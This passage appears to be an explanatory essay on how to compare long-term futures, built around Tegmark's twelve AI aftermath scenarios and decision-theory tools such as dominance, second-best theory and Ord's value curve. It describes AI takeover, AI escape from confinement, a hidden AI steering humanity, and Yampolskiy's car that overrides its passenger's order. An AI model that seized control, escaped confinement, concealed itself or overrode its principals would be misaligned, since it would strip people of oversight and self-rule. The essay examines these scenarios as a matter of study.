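# How to compare long-term futures when every option has serious costs

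## Tables of long-term futures and what counts as a cost

People who write about humanity's long-term future often compare several possible outcomes to decide which to aim for or avoid. They use an outcome table, a list or grid that describes each future, and sometimes scores it, on criteria such as safety, welfare or self-government. Governments use a similar method, called multi-criteria analysis, to compare policies and projects. But every long-term future in these tables tends to include something many people would refuse to accept, so critics conclude that the tables offer no good choice.

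In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) tabulated twelve such futures. Each is a possible aftermath, over the next 10,000 years or so, of the race to build AI that matches human intelligence. Some include superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, and in others nobody ever builds it. Some also include cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads (human minds that run as software). Tegmark chose the twelve to span the range of possibilities, not to list them all. *Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak) divides the range into five scenarios instead.

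| Future | What it is | Main cost, as Tegmark describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligent AIs live side by side, and property rights keep the peace | Nothing beyond property rights restrains cruelty or relieves misery, in people or in conscious machines |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI runs the world under strict rules, and most people approve | People live in comfort without collective self-rule, and many find their lives pointless |
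| Egalitarian utopia | There is no superintelligence; humans, cyborgs and uploads share free goods and a guaranteed income | Intelligent robots work as slaves, and the arrangement may not survive the eventual arrival of superintelligence |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligent AI blocks any rival superintelligence and otherwise leaves humans alone | Technological progress stalls for good, and the AI does nothing to prevent suffering or even extinction |
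| Protector god | A hidden AI steers events towards human happiness while people feel in control | The AI lets some preventable suffering happen so as to stay hidden |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligent AI and use what it invents | Everything depends on who controls the AI, which may itself suffer, or escape |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and kills all humans | Humanity ends, possibly for the sake of a trivial goal |
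| Descendants | AIs gradually replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | No humans remain, and nobody can hold the heirs to human values |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive | The humans feel like zoo animals, and the AI provides for little beyond their basic needs |
| 1984 | A human-run surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence | Nobody can safely dissent or change the rules, and the benefits of superintelligence never arrive |
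| Reversion | Humanity returns to early medieval farming and forgets modern technology | An engineered pandemic kills most people on the way there, and the survivors have no defence against an asteroid |
| Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out by other means, such as nuclear war, before anyone builds superintelligence | Humanity ends and nothing replaces it |

Tegmark grants that all twelve futures "involve objectionable elements". He found no consensus among his friends and colleagues on which they preferred, and he asked the public the same question in the *Superintelligence survey* (2017) that accompanies the book.

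How bad the futures look depends partly on how much a table leaves out. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) gives a line to each of Tegmark's twelve futures and was written for the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. The line on the egalitarian utopia mentions peaceful coexistence, the abolition of property and a guaranteed income, but none of the drawbacks described in his book. Conn also interviewed Tegmark, and remarked in the conversation, published as *Transcript* (Davey, 2017), that the ideal version of each future sounded nice until the pitfalls came up. Tegmark answered that he had drawn up the scenarios because people dwell too much on the futures they fear. He wanted them to say first what kind of society they would like, and then to talk about the obstacles. The table was therefore meant to start a discussion, and he left readers to judge the futures themselves.

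### Whose cost, and by what criterion

People who accept every fact in a description of a future can still disagree about which of them are costs. The Gatekeeper's ban on rival superintelligence, for example, stalls progress. Tegmark expects many religious people to welcome the ban because they object to building a machine with godlike powers. He expects critics to call it a terrible and irrevocable loss, since humanity might need superintelligence to settle other solar systems.

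Before describing the futures, Tegmark asks his readers seven questions, and their answers serve as criteria for judging them. He asks whether they want superintelligence to exist, whether humans should survive and in what form, and whether humans or machines should be in control. He also asks whether AIs should be conscious, whether to aim for more happiness or less suffering, and whether life should spread into space. Finally, he asks whether a future civilisation needs a purpose that today's humans could sympathise with, or whether it is enough for its members to be content. A reader who wants humans in control will rank the benevolent dictator lower, while one who cares mostly about suffering may rank it near the top.

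The harms also fall on different parties. In the egalitarian utopia, people live well while robots do nearly all the work, and if the robots have experiences, they are the ones harmed by the arrangement. The enslaved god scenario raises the same worry about a single, far more intelligent mind. Tegmark considers building only AIs that have no consciousness, which would remove the victim, but he calls this a risky gamble. If such an AI escaped and eliminated humanity, there might be nobody left anywhere to experience anything, which he regards as arguably the worst outcome imaginable.

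A cost can count even if nobody feels it. In the 1984 future, the state has deleted the idea of superintelligence from the historical record, so most people have never heard of it and do not miss it. In the protector god future, many people doubt that the AI exists, so they cannot complain that it let a disaster happen. An observer who recorded only the inhabitants' complaints would miss most of these costs.

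### Futures and policies

Each row of the table is a future, meaning a state of the world or a long stretch of history. People can't choose a future directly. They can only adopt a policy, which leads to one future or another with some probability. For example, a company or a government that wants the enslaved god can only try to confine an AI, and Tegmark describes several ways the attempt could lead to a different future. The AI might break out. If rival groups each held a confined AI, whoever believed theirs was stronger might strike first. Or the controllers might start with noble aims that drift, over a few generations, into something horrible for everyone else. A person can therefore like the enslaved god as a future and reject the policy of trying for it. Someone else might find the Gatekeeper's world stunted but still support building a Gatekeeper as protection against the Conquerors.

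Carrying on as at present is also a policy, and it has no row in the table. Tegmark gives a calculation that shows how misleading it would be to treat it as a safe default. Suppose that the chance of an accidental nuclear war is one in a thousand every year. The chance of getting through 10,000 years without such a war is then 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which comes to about 0.005%, so the chance of at least one war is

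1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

He thinks it highly unlikely that the true yearly risk is as low as one in a thousand. The calculation makes the strong assumption that nobody changes their behaviour for ten millennia. Nuclear war also differs from the self-destruction in the table, because most scientists guess that some people would survive it. Still, a policy that looks tolerable each year can lead almost certainly to a catastrophe that no reasonable leader would want.

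Separating the route from the destination also helps to sort the costs. In Tegmark's account of Reversion, an engineered pandemic cuts the world's population to about 100 million. Those deaths are a cost of the route, and a humanity that drifted back to medieval farming peacefully would avoid them. It would still be just as helpless against an asteroid, which is a cost of the destination. Tegmark observes that Conquerors and Descendants are remarkably similar over the billions of years ahead and differ only in how the last human generations fare, which is part of the route. Anyone who scored only the end state would have to give the two the same marks, and many people would take that as a reason to score more than the end state.

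### Ranking, rating and dominance

Tegmark invites his readers to rank the futures from best to worst. Project teams that follow the ACT Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach*, official guidance in the Australian Capital Territory, rate the options before ranking them. They first decide on the criteria and the relative importance of each, then rate every option on every criterion. Finally, they rank the options and justify the result in writing.

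A ranking doesn't show whether its top option is any good. If Conquerors and Self-destruction were the only two of the twelve futures left, a reader could still rank one above the other, perhaps because an AI civilisation is better than none, even though humanity is extinct in both. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* defines the method as one for selecting from, or ranking, a set of choices, which is a separate task from judging whether any of them is good enough. A pass-or-fail rating can show that both of these futures fail, or that four others pass, but not which of the four to prefer.

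One comparison needs no judgement about how much each criterion matters. A future dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Write *v*ᵢ(A) for how well future A does on criterion *i*. Then A dominates B if

*v*ᵢ(A) ≥ *v*ᵢ(B) for every *i*, and *v*ᵢ(A) > *v*ᵢ(B) for at least one *i*.

B is then a dominated option, and nobody who accepts the criteria has a reason to choose it while A is available. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, another British guide, includes the check for dominance in the step where analysts draw up the grid of options and scores. Tegmark's descriptions are detailed enough for a small grid of this kind.

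| Future | Human welfare | Collective self-rule | Level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | High | None | Very advanced |
| Zookeeper | Low | None | Very advanced |
| Gatekeeper | Depends on what humans do | Yes | Stalled |

On these criteria the benevolent dictator dominates the zookeeper. Neither allows self-rule and both have an all-powerful AI's technology, but the dictator provides education and fun, while the zookeeper provides only food, safety and enough stimulation to keep the humans interesting to watch. The Gatekeeper and the dictator both have grave costs, but neither dominates the other, because the Gatekeeper does better on self-rule and worse on technology, so having a grave cost doesn't by itself make an option dominated. Dominance also depends on which criteria the table includes. Adding one for what the AI does with the rest of the cosmos might favour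 the zookeeper, and then the dictator would no longer dominate it.

Removing the dominated futures does not remove all the drawbacks. If two of the remaining futures have different scores, each must do worse than the other on at least one criterion, since otherwise one would dominate. A table with several such futures will therefore show a drawback in every row, even if all the futures are splendid. So the fact that every future has a drawback is weak evidence that the futures are bad. Judging how bad they are requires knowing the size of the drawbacks, which the dominance test does not measure.

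### Three meanings of "suboptimal"

A suboptimal option is one that is worse than some standard, so the complaint that all the options are suboptimal means different things depending on the standard. The standard may be an imaginable ideal. An ideal can combine advantages that no actual history could deliver together, so every future may well fall short of it. The standard may instead be the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. The claim that a future falls short of that is partly a claim about what is possible, and it could be false. Or the standard may be a minimum, a list of conditions that any tolerable future has to meet. A future that meets the stated minimum is acceptable, whether or not something better is possible.

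If overall value could be measured on a single scale, the minimum acceptable level M would normally lie below the best feasible future F, and F would lie at or below the ideal I. A future below M would then be suboptimal in every sense, while one between M and F would be acceptable but still suboptimal. But someone with strict enough principles may set M above F, and then no feasible future is acceptable.

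The verdicts differ on the benevolent dictator. In Tegmark's description, the AI has abolished poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, from religious communities to a sector for parties. Children learn that they may move to another sector, and an adult who breaks a local rule can generally choose between the punishment and leaving for good. Everyone also wears a device that can watch, sedate or execute them, and the AI limits how many children people have. Those who want humans to run their own affairs keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal.

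The benevolent dictator future is plainly worse than an imaginable ideal, because we can imagine the same health and plenty under a government that people control. It may still be acceptable, depending on the minimum we set. If the minimum is that nobody is poor, nobody suffers from a curable disease, and anyone outside prison may leave a community whose rules they reject, then this future is acceptable, though suboptimal in the first sense. If the minimum also includes self-government, the same future fails.

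It is harder to tell whether the benevolent dictator scenario also falls short of the best feasible future, because that depends on whether humans could have both the technology and the control. Tegmark presents the enslaved god scenario as the hope of having both, then explains why it might not last.

Some people hold that no future on such a list is acceptable, because each violates a condition that no benefit can make up for. Others think we can still rank the futures and prefer the least bad one, even if none meets the minimum. Some think a future can be good enough even if it falls well short of the best feasible one, but people who think most of the possible value is at stake disagree. Still others would postpone choosing a final future, or divide the future so that different groups can live in different ways.

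## The view that no listed future is acceptable

A reader of Tegmark's table may think some of the twelve futures are worse than others and still reject them all, on the grounds that each breaks a condition any tolerable future must meet. People reach this view through separate arguments about power, wrongdoing and suffering, each of which sets a different condition.

### Who could safely hold the power

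Omnicide means the killing of all or almost all humans. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could cause it by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. They leave solutions aside, but remark that most solutions involve balancing security and liberty, for both humans and AI systems. They also note, as a tautology, that omnicide can be prevented only if the power to prevent it exists somewhere, whether in one place or spread among many.

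In Tegmark's 1984 future, a state can block superintelligence. In his Gatekeeper future, a machine can. Nobody can in his egalitarian utopia, which is why that utopia may not last.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that neither humans nor machines can hold such power acceptably. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asks how humanity could stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car obeys even if the order is dangerous, stopping at once in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car takes over the decision and, without waiting for an order, drives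 the passenger to the gym because it believes a workout would do them good.

Yampolskiy sees the same conflict in who governs the world. Humans give contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, so keeping them in charge isn't safe. Putting an AI in charge avoids their bad orders but leaves them subject to whatever it decides. He grants that the AI might not destroy them. But political philosophers in the republican tradition hold that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Yampolskiy also doesn't think people could escape the choice by merging with machines, because the human brain would be the slow part of the combination and would eventually stop being part of it.

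Better engineering might make the human side of the problem worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers an AI that is strong enough to dominate humanity and reliably pursues the goals of the people who control it. Those people could then dominate everyone else, in whatever way they liked. The argument as a whole runs like this:

1. Avoiding catastrophe requires that someone or something has the power to prevent it.
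2. Either humans or AIs have that power.
3. If humans have it, they may misuse it catastrophically.
4. If AIs have it, humans no longer govern themselves.
5. A future is acceptable only if it is safe and humans govern themselves.
6. So no future is acceptable.

The choice between humans and AIs is less stark than the argument implies, because control comes in degrees and many parties can have some of it at once. Tegmark's Gatekeeper, for example, leaves humans in charge of everything except superintelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a political party and a school teacher as examples of who can be in control, and notes that people can lose varying amounts of control to AI far below superintelligence.

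Yampolskiy would answer that shared control can't last, because a less intelligent agent can't control a more intelligent one forever. Part of his case is a proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof rules out predicting every decision, but control may not require that. A beginner who can't predict a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions could do better than chance. He is also more certain than others have found the evidence to justify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI with the wrong goals poses a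 large existential risk or that it poses none.

The condition that a future be both safe and self-governed also needs to specify how much safety is enough. Yampolskiy wants complete safety because he thinks partial safety means nothing when humanity's existence is at stake. A world without advanced AI also fails that standard, because it still has nuclear weapons. But he ends his paper by urging more safety research, arguing that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which he calls a lot better than doing nothing. That advice makes sense only if some partially safe futures are better than others.

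The argument about power is strongest as a claim about the ideal. If Yampolskiy is right, no future with superintelligence can have both complete safety and complete self-rule, so every such future falls short of an ideal that combines them. To conclude that all these futures are unacceptable, a person must also insist on having both in full. Critch and Tsimerman accept that the power must exist somewhere, but they don't draw that conclusion. They believe there are many potential solutions if people are attentive and cooperate.

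### The tragic question

In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum separates two questions that a ranking tends to merge. She argues that people face "the obvious question" of what to do in every choice, and that sometimes they should also ask "the tragic question" of whether any of the alternatives is free of serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses of each option, helps only with the obvious question. Nussbaum objects that it often hides the tragic one by making the obvious question seem like the only one.

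An outcome table can make a future look acceptable just because it scores highest. If an analyst scores twelve futures and adds up the points, one of them will come top even if every way of reaching it involves a terrible wrong. Sophocles' Antigone must either break the law of her city or leave her brother unburied. Someone could give her the right advice about which to choose, and she might still do wrong by following it.

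Nussbaum's everyday example comes from Harvard, where she began as an assistant professor. Schwenkler quotes her account in *A “Tragic Question” of Academic Life*. The philosophy department held its colloquia at 5 p.m., when the child care centres closed, so parents of young children had to fail either their colleagues or their children. They could settle each clash, but often neither choice seemed morally acceptable. The men who had set the timetable had never thought about the problem, and nobody felt able to mention it. Things changed after the philosopher Robert Nozick stood up during a lecture that had run past six and announced that he had to collect his son from hockey practice.

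The example shows why Nussbaum thinks the tragic question is worth asking even when it doesn't change the decision. Asking it draws attention to the arrangements that force the choice, which people can sometimes change. She applies the idea to citizens' basic entitlements, such as those a constitution might guarantee. A government that can't honour two of these at once has to decide which to breach now, but it also has a reason to work towards a society in which it could honour both.

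Freedom from serious wrongdoing is a minimum standard, so Nussbaum's tragic question bears on whether an option is acceptable. But it applies to policies, such as releasing the pandemic that leads to Tegmark's Reversion or confining an AI that may be conscious, rather than to the futures that result, because wrongdoing is something people do. If an asteroid killed the farmers of Reversion, that would be a disaster, but nobody would have done wrong. People could also do something monstrous to bring about a future that its inhabitants loved. Even if every available policy involved a serious wrong, some of the resulting futures might still be good to live in.

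Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can ever face a choice in which every option is wrong. Nussbaum thinks this can happen. Schwenkler admires her essay but disagrees, and holds that people can take the tragic question seriously without believing in inescapable wrongs. If he is right, at least one policy is always permissible, and the view that every policy is wrong would have to be weakened to the claim that every policy involves a grave loss.

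### Costs that no benefit offsets

In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), a joyful city depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep alone in a dark room. They all know that their happiness would end if anyone helped the child. Tomasik describes several reactions to the story in *Omelas and Space Colonization*. Some readers think the city's joy outweighs the child's misery, as Tomasik did when he read the story in 2006. Others object that the arrangement is unfair, though they might accept a city where everyone suffered a little for their own greater joy. Others hold that no amount of happiness makes up for such misery, and Tomasik now leans that way. His view is a strong example of suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to preventing suffering.

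The difference between outweighing and refusing to weigh can be written down. Let *b*(A) be the benefits in future A and *s*(A) the amount of extreme suffering in it. Someone who weighs the two might judge the future by

*V*(A) = *b*(A) − *w* × *s*(A),

where *w* is the amount of benefit needed to offset one unit of suffering. However large *w* is, a sufficiently splendid future has a positive total. Someone who refuses to weigh them sets a condition instead: A is acceptable only if *s*(A) = 0, whatever the value of *b*(A).

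That condition would be hard to meet in a large future. Even a civilisation that protected all but one in a billion of its ten trillion minds from extreme suffering would leave 10,000 victims. Tomasik argues that settling space would mean far more minds and computing power, and so more capacity to produce suffering. The suffering need not be intended, just as nobody in Omelas wants the child to suffer. He considers Omelas much better than almost any future we can realistically expect, because those futures would probably have a much higher ratio of suffering to happiness.

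The most direct way to call a future unacceptable is to set a limit on suffering that no benefit can justify exceeding. Even the best feasible future could fail this condition. Yet a condition about suffering alone doesn't exclude every kind of future. Tomasik doesn't regard non-existence as bad, because nobody suffers in it. A world that had peacefully run out of beings able to suffer would meet the condition, although most people would be appalled by it. To rule out empty worlds as well, a person needs to hold that no benefit can offset some other harm, such as human extinction.

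Someone can also conclude that no future is acceptable by combining different people's objections. Tomasik sees no acceptable way to prevent long-run technological progress, because most people would consider both societal collapse and a world government that banned technology dystopian. But suppose one reader rejects every future with superintelligence and another rejects every future without it. Together they have rejected all twelve of Tegmark's futures, though each has rejected only some of them. Anyone who reports that no future is acceptable should therefore specify who rejects them all.

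Tomasik doesn't conclude that people who share his priorities should refuse to take part. In a separate essay, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) judges that space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. But he advises those who want to reduce suffering to let others pursue colonisation in exchange for stronger safeguards. He can recommend that bargain because he thinks some of the futures he dislikes are much worse than others.

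### Critique or complaint

The present world also contains extreme suffering, as did every past century. A condition that rejects all of history may be correct, but it gives no particular reason to choose one future over another. The philosopher Joseph Heath (2025) makes a general objection of this kind in *Hussain on the Market*, where he argues that a critique of an economic system such as capitalism has to identify a fault that some feasible alternative lacks. If every feasible system has the fault, he argues, the critic is only complaining about the human condition, or "kvetching".

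One of Heath's examples is a story the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen told about his father, Morrie, a dress cutter whose employer dismissed him at 69 because there wasn't enough work. Cohen blamed the market for treating people as disposable. Heath replies that customers apparently wanted fewer dresses, and that any economy in which people produce things for one another must move workers around when needs change. A socialist economy might have found Morrie another job, and Heath allows that one could object to how the employer treated him. But he doesn't think that Morrie losing his job because demand fell is an objection to capitalism in particular.

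Much depends on which alternatives are feasible, which Heath argues is usually a moral question. A government could plan an economy more easily if it abolished most specialised work, and it could get more cooperation from citizens by coercing them. Such systems are possible, but few socialists want them. Heath therefore calls a proposal infeasible if the status quo dominates it, or if it does so badly on some important value that no reasonable person, meaning someone who cares about all the values at stake, would endorse it. He lists six values for socialists: efficiency, equality, progress, personal freedom, freedom from coercion, and solidarity. No system does perfectly on all six, so any system will be unjust in some respect, but it may still be just all things considered if it is the best compromise.

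Heath draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticized what he called the "nirvana approach" to policy. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes the main passage. People who take this approach compare an existing institution with an ideal, find a gap, and conclude that the institution is inefficient. Demsetz wanted them to compare real institutions with one another. They could still use the ideal as a standard if they measured every alternative against it. Amartya Sen, by contrast, argues that comparison needs no ideal at all. Demsetz thought the nirvana approach can lead people to assume that the alternatives are better, to expect benefits without costs, and to suppose that people could be different from how they are. Someone who rejects the benevolent dictator because humans could run the same technology wisely for 10,000 years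 may be making the third mistake.

Taken literally, Demsetz's rule would leave no futures to compare, because none of them is real yet. Heath finds the rule too strict even for economics, since it excludes untried but feasible proposals. He asks analysts to idealise all the options to roughly the same degree. Comparing Tegmark's full account of the benevolent dictator, with its surveillance and punishments, with Conn's one-line version of the egalitarian utopia fails Heath's standard.

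Heath's test is a problem for very general arguments. If no feasible arrangement can provide both complete safety and complete self-rule, then lacking one of them is not a fault specific to the benevolent dictator. The more futures Yampolskiy's dilemma covers, the weaker it is as an objection to any one of them. More specific objections pass the test. A society that relies on enslaved robots has a fault that a society without them lacks, so objecting to the enslavement is a critique in Heath's sense.

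The test also implies that to prove a future is suboptimal, meaning worse than the best feasible one, a critic has to describe a better future and give reasons to think it could happen. Each of the arguments about power, wrongdoing and suffering can by itself show at most that a future falls short of an ideal or fails to meet a minimum.

But Heath's test works less well for the long-term future than for capitalism. He judges proposals against a status quo that he thinks most people have come to accept. People comparing futures have no such baseline, since carrying on as at present is itself a gamble. And if every future in a table is unacceptably bad on some value, then all of them are infeasible by Heath's definition. Someone who rejects them all can accept that definition and reply that the lack of a feasible alternative is the problem.

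### What a forced choice leaves behind

Defenders of uncompromising criticism deny that it has to be comparative. Heath quotes the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, who argues that locking someone in a cage for no good reason is unjust even if no feasible state of affairs is free of cages. Heath answers that if nobody can do anything about the cage, the prisoner's situation is unfortunate but not unjust. If people could open it, but only by doing something that no reasonable person would support, there is a good reason to keep it shut. The prisoner suffers an injustice in one respect, but the arrangement isn't unjust all things considered.

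A defender can accept that distinction and still think Heath has left something out. Even if the jailers are right to keep the cage shut, they may owe the prisoner an apology, the best conditions they can provide, and a continued search for another way. Some philosophers call the obligations that remain after a justified choice a moral remainder.

The same goes for choices between futures. Suppose that people build a Gatekeeper because every other policy they can find carries a high risk of extinction. Doing so closes off options for all later generations, and if the builders regard that as a wrong, they have a reason to give those generations a way to reverse the decision. Yampolskiy recommends an "undo" button whichever path humanity takes, and warns that some proposals for AI don't allow for one. Or suppose that people settle for the egalitarian utopia and its robots turn out to be conscious.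 The owners would then owe the robots compensation, and would have reason to develop machines that can do the work without experiencing anything. Remorse can help if it keeps people from treating the arrangement as normal. But nobody can make amends to people who no longer exist, so for futures like Conquerors or Self-destruction the only useful response is to act beforehand.

Dwelling on a forced choice may also teach people to accept it, even when, as at Harvard, only a timetable forces it. A commenter on Schwenkler's post objects that Greek tragedies usually reconciled their audiences to hardship. Agamemnon has to sacrifice either his army or his daughter, and no reform of kingship would have spared him that choice. Schwenkler replies that the Greeks may have been mistaken about what was inevitable.

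That example also shows a limit to Heath's advice that complaining about what nobody can change is a poor use of time. People often don't know what they can change until someone complains and others start looking for alternatives. Nussbaum could have met Heath's demand for an alternative by proposing an earlier hour. Someone who objects to every known way of controlling superintelligence may have no such alternative to propose yet, but the objection can still be a reason to fund the search for one. It is a weaker reason to refuse to choose in the meantime, particularly if refusing means continuing a dangerous status quo.

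### From the listed futures to every future

Finding a fatal flaw in each of Tegmark's twelve futures wouldn't show that every possible future has one, because there are many more possible futures than he lists. Yampolskiy quotes a warning on this point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

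A list can still provide some evidence. Imagine that one possible future in ten were acceptable and that someone drew twelve at random. The chance that all twelve would be unacceptable is

0.9^12 ≈ 28%,

so a clean sweep of failures would be unsurprising even though acceptable futures were fairly common. Tegmark's twelve aren't a random sample, and lists of futures have gaps of their own, so nobody can calculate the real figure. Each entry also bundles together features that could come apart. A reader who objects mainly to the devices that the benevolent dictator makes everyone wear, for example, has rejected one version of that future and not the whole family.

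A critic who wants to rule out futures beyond the list needs an argument that doesn't depend on the list. Yampolskiy tries to give one, and he quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who advises that when someone proves no method of a certain kind can solve a problem, readers should look carefully at methods of other kinds. Lipton also complains that people who write impossibility proofs are often careless about whether they have covered every approach. Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a single superintelligence that keeps improving itself. In his conclusion, he also considers moratoriums, partial bans, and a collection of powerful but narrow AI systems that people could control more easily one by one. He hopes that such a collection would outperform humans in some fields and leave them partly in control. It isn't among Tegmark's twelve futures, and Yampolskiy doesn't prove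 that it would be safe. But to show that no possible future is acceptable, a critic would have to show that this one fails too.

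## The view that futures can be ranked without an acceptable one

Even if a critic showed that every possible future fails, people would still have to adopt some policy, and some policies would lead to far worse futures than others. In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen argues that people can choose sensibly without a perfect option. He criticises a tradition in political philosophy, from Thomas Hobbes to John Rawls, that tries to describe perfectly just institutions. Choosing between feasible options requires a way to compare them, which a description of perfection doesn't supply.

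One of Amartya Sen's examples is the choice between a Picasso and a Dalí. Believing that the Mona Lisa is the perfect picture doesn't help a buyer decide which of the two is better, and a buyer with no idea of the perfect picture can still prefer one. openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and idea of justice* makes the same point with mountains. Knowing that Everest is taller than both Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley doesn't help anyone find out which of those two is taller. Options can also be ranked when none of them meets a minimum standard. A climber who cares only about peaks above 8,000 metres would reject both mountains, but McKinley would still be taller than Kilimanjaro.

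Sen also doubts that even impartial people would agree on what a perfectly just society is, but they may agree on comparisons, for different reasons. Critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq objected that it lacked international agreement, that its planners were badly informed, that the American public had been given false information, or that it would increase violence. Sen argues that if all the objections that survive scrutiny lead to the same verdict, nobody needs to settle which matters most. In the same way, two people might agree that Tegmark's Self-destruction is worse than his benevolent dictator, one because of the deaths and the other because of the lost future. They can agree on this even if neither knows how to rank the dictator against the Gatekeeper.

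### When a better step leads away from the best

You can compare two other mountains without knowing anything about Everest, but to climb Everest you need to know where it is, because the way there may go downhill. The philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018), replying to critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, gives a political example. A society can run each of four domains by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, which allows 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Gaus supposes that a socialist scores some of them for justice.

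| Arrangement | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Step away from it | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Voting on public goods copies a feature of the ideal, but while the market still sets incomes, the wealthy may dominate the vote and make society less just. Letting bureaucrats set incomes might distribute money more fairly, but Gaus counts it as a step away from the ideal because it gives unelected experts great control over the economy. If the four domains did not affect one another, copying a feature of the ideal could never lower the score. Gaus argues that when many institutions interact, improving things now will almost certainly conflict at some point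 with approaching the ideal.

That doesn't mean people should head for the ideal. They understand arrangements close to their own much better than distant ones, and Gaus expects them to revise their ideal drastically as they get nearer to it. His argument is also compatible with Sen's main point, since the socialist is still comparing options. But a person who ranks policies should compare the whole course of events that each one starts, because a policy such as building a Gatekeeper might improve on the present and still close off the best futures.

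### Why counting ticks misleads

In Gaus's example, the arrangement that shares two features with the ideal scores lower than the two that share only one. Economists call the general problem the theory of the second best, after a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. If people can't meet one condition of an ideal, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Breaking another condition may even help, according to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, which otherwise criticizes how economists use the idea.

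Suppose buyers will take *Q* units of a product at a price of 100 − *Q* dollars. Each unit costs $20 to make and does $50 of damage by polluting a river. In the ideal arrangement, firms compete and pay for the damage they do. The net benefit to everyone, counting the damage, is 30*Q* − *Q*²/2.

| Do firms compete? | Do they pay for the damage? | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 | $450 |
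| No | No | 40 | $400 |
| No | Yes | 15 | $337.50 |
| Yes | No | 80 | −$800 |

Competing firms sell until the price falls to what a unit costs them, while a single firm sells less to keep the price up. When nobody pays for pollution, the monopoly's lower output happens to protect the river, and breaking up the monopoly doubles the damage. Having neither competition nor a charge for pollution is better than having only one of them. An analyst who ranked the rows by counting ticks would put the second row last because it has none, even though it is nearly as good as the ideal.

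Outcome tables can mislead in the same way. An ideal future with superintelligence might require the AI to obey the people who control it and those people to be accountable to everyone else. If a dictator controls the AI, perfect obedience could be its worst feature, because a less obedient AI might refuse some orders.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests an exception. If a table lists only things that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. More health or less pain is an improvement if nothing else of value changes, whereas more competition can do harm because competition is only a means. This is a reason to fill a table with ends instead of the institutions meant to deliver them. Checking for dominance is also safer with ends, since a future that does better on every one of them is better overall.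 Ticks would still not show the size of each difference, and people would still need to decide what "closest" means when one future has more health and another more freedom.

### The area under a curve

A single measure of value would avoid some of these problems. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats a future as a curve that shows how much value humanity achieves at each moment. Write *v*(*t*) for the value per year at time *t*, and τ for the time when humanity's future ends. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

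*V* = ∫₀^τ *v*(*t*) d*t* = average value per year × duration.

Two futures can be ranked even if neither is acceptable. In a model that multiplies a future's value per year by the number of years it lasts, a future worth 10 units a year for 1,000 years has a total value of 10,000, and one worth 4 units a year for 10,000 years has a total value of 40,000. The second is four times as good in this model, although anyone choosing between a typical year in each would prefer the first.

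The result depends on several assumptions. Ord assumes that value is at least roughly a quantity and that each part of it belongs to a particular time, so the years can be added up. Someone who cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live would reject that and might put the 10-unit future first. Ord also gives later years the same weight as earlier ones, whereas economists often discount the future. Even a discount rate of 0.1% a year would reverse the ranking, with totals of about 6,300 for the short future and 4,000 for the long one. He rejects such discounting because he thinks people matter equally whenever they live. He also leaves out considerations other than value, such as unbreakable rules, so the future with the largest area could still involve breaking one.

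The same framework applies to smaller changes. In the long future, an improvement of 0.1 units in every year would add 1,000. If humanity had an 80% chance of surviving to have that future, and the alternative were worth nothing, the expected value would be 32,000. Raising the chance to 81% would add 400. Speeding up progress is less valuable than it might seem. Ord considers a policy that brings every later stage forward by one year. If the end date is fixed, for example by the death of the sun, people swap a year at today's level for an extra year at the final level, which gains nothing if the two levels are equal. If the end comes from a technology people invent, it may also arrive a year earlier, and humanity loses a year.

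### Extinction as zero

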